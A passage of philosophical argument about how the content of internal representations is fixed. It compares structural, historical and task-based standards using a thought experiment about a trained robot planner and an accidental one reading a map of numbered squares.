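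So if we follow Williams, the structural theory needs help from history. Or it could take its standard of success from another source, such as the purpose people use the system for or, on Nanay's account, what would contribute to an organism's fitness. A researcher can also choose a task, as Williams says Harding does. That is often enough for an experiment, but the state's content then depends partly on which task the researcher chose.

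An accurate map would help the planner whether it was supposed to reach blue or red, so a very general standard might be enough to work out what the map is about before we decide what the goal is. A goal state that picked out the entry for square 6 would then be about square 6. This approach assumes that the planner usually reaches its goal. If the entry we call 6 really stands for square 4, the planner is always wrong about where it is and always ends up on the wrong side of the ring. We can reject that interpretation for a trained robot, because training kept the states that led to success. We have no such reason to reject it for the accidental planner, which came from random bits in a memory chip. We could point out that the camera updates entry 6 when it sees square 6, but this makes content depend on causes again, and yellow light can make the camera write 3 for a purple square.
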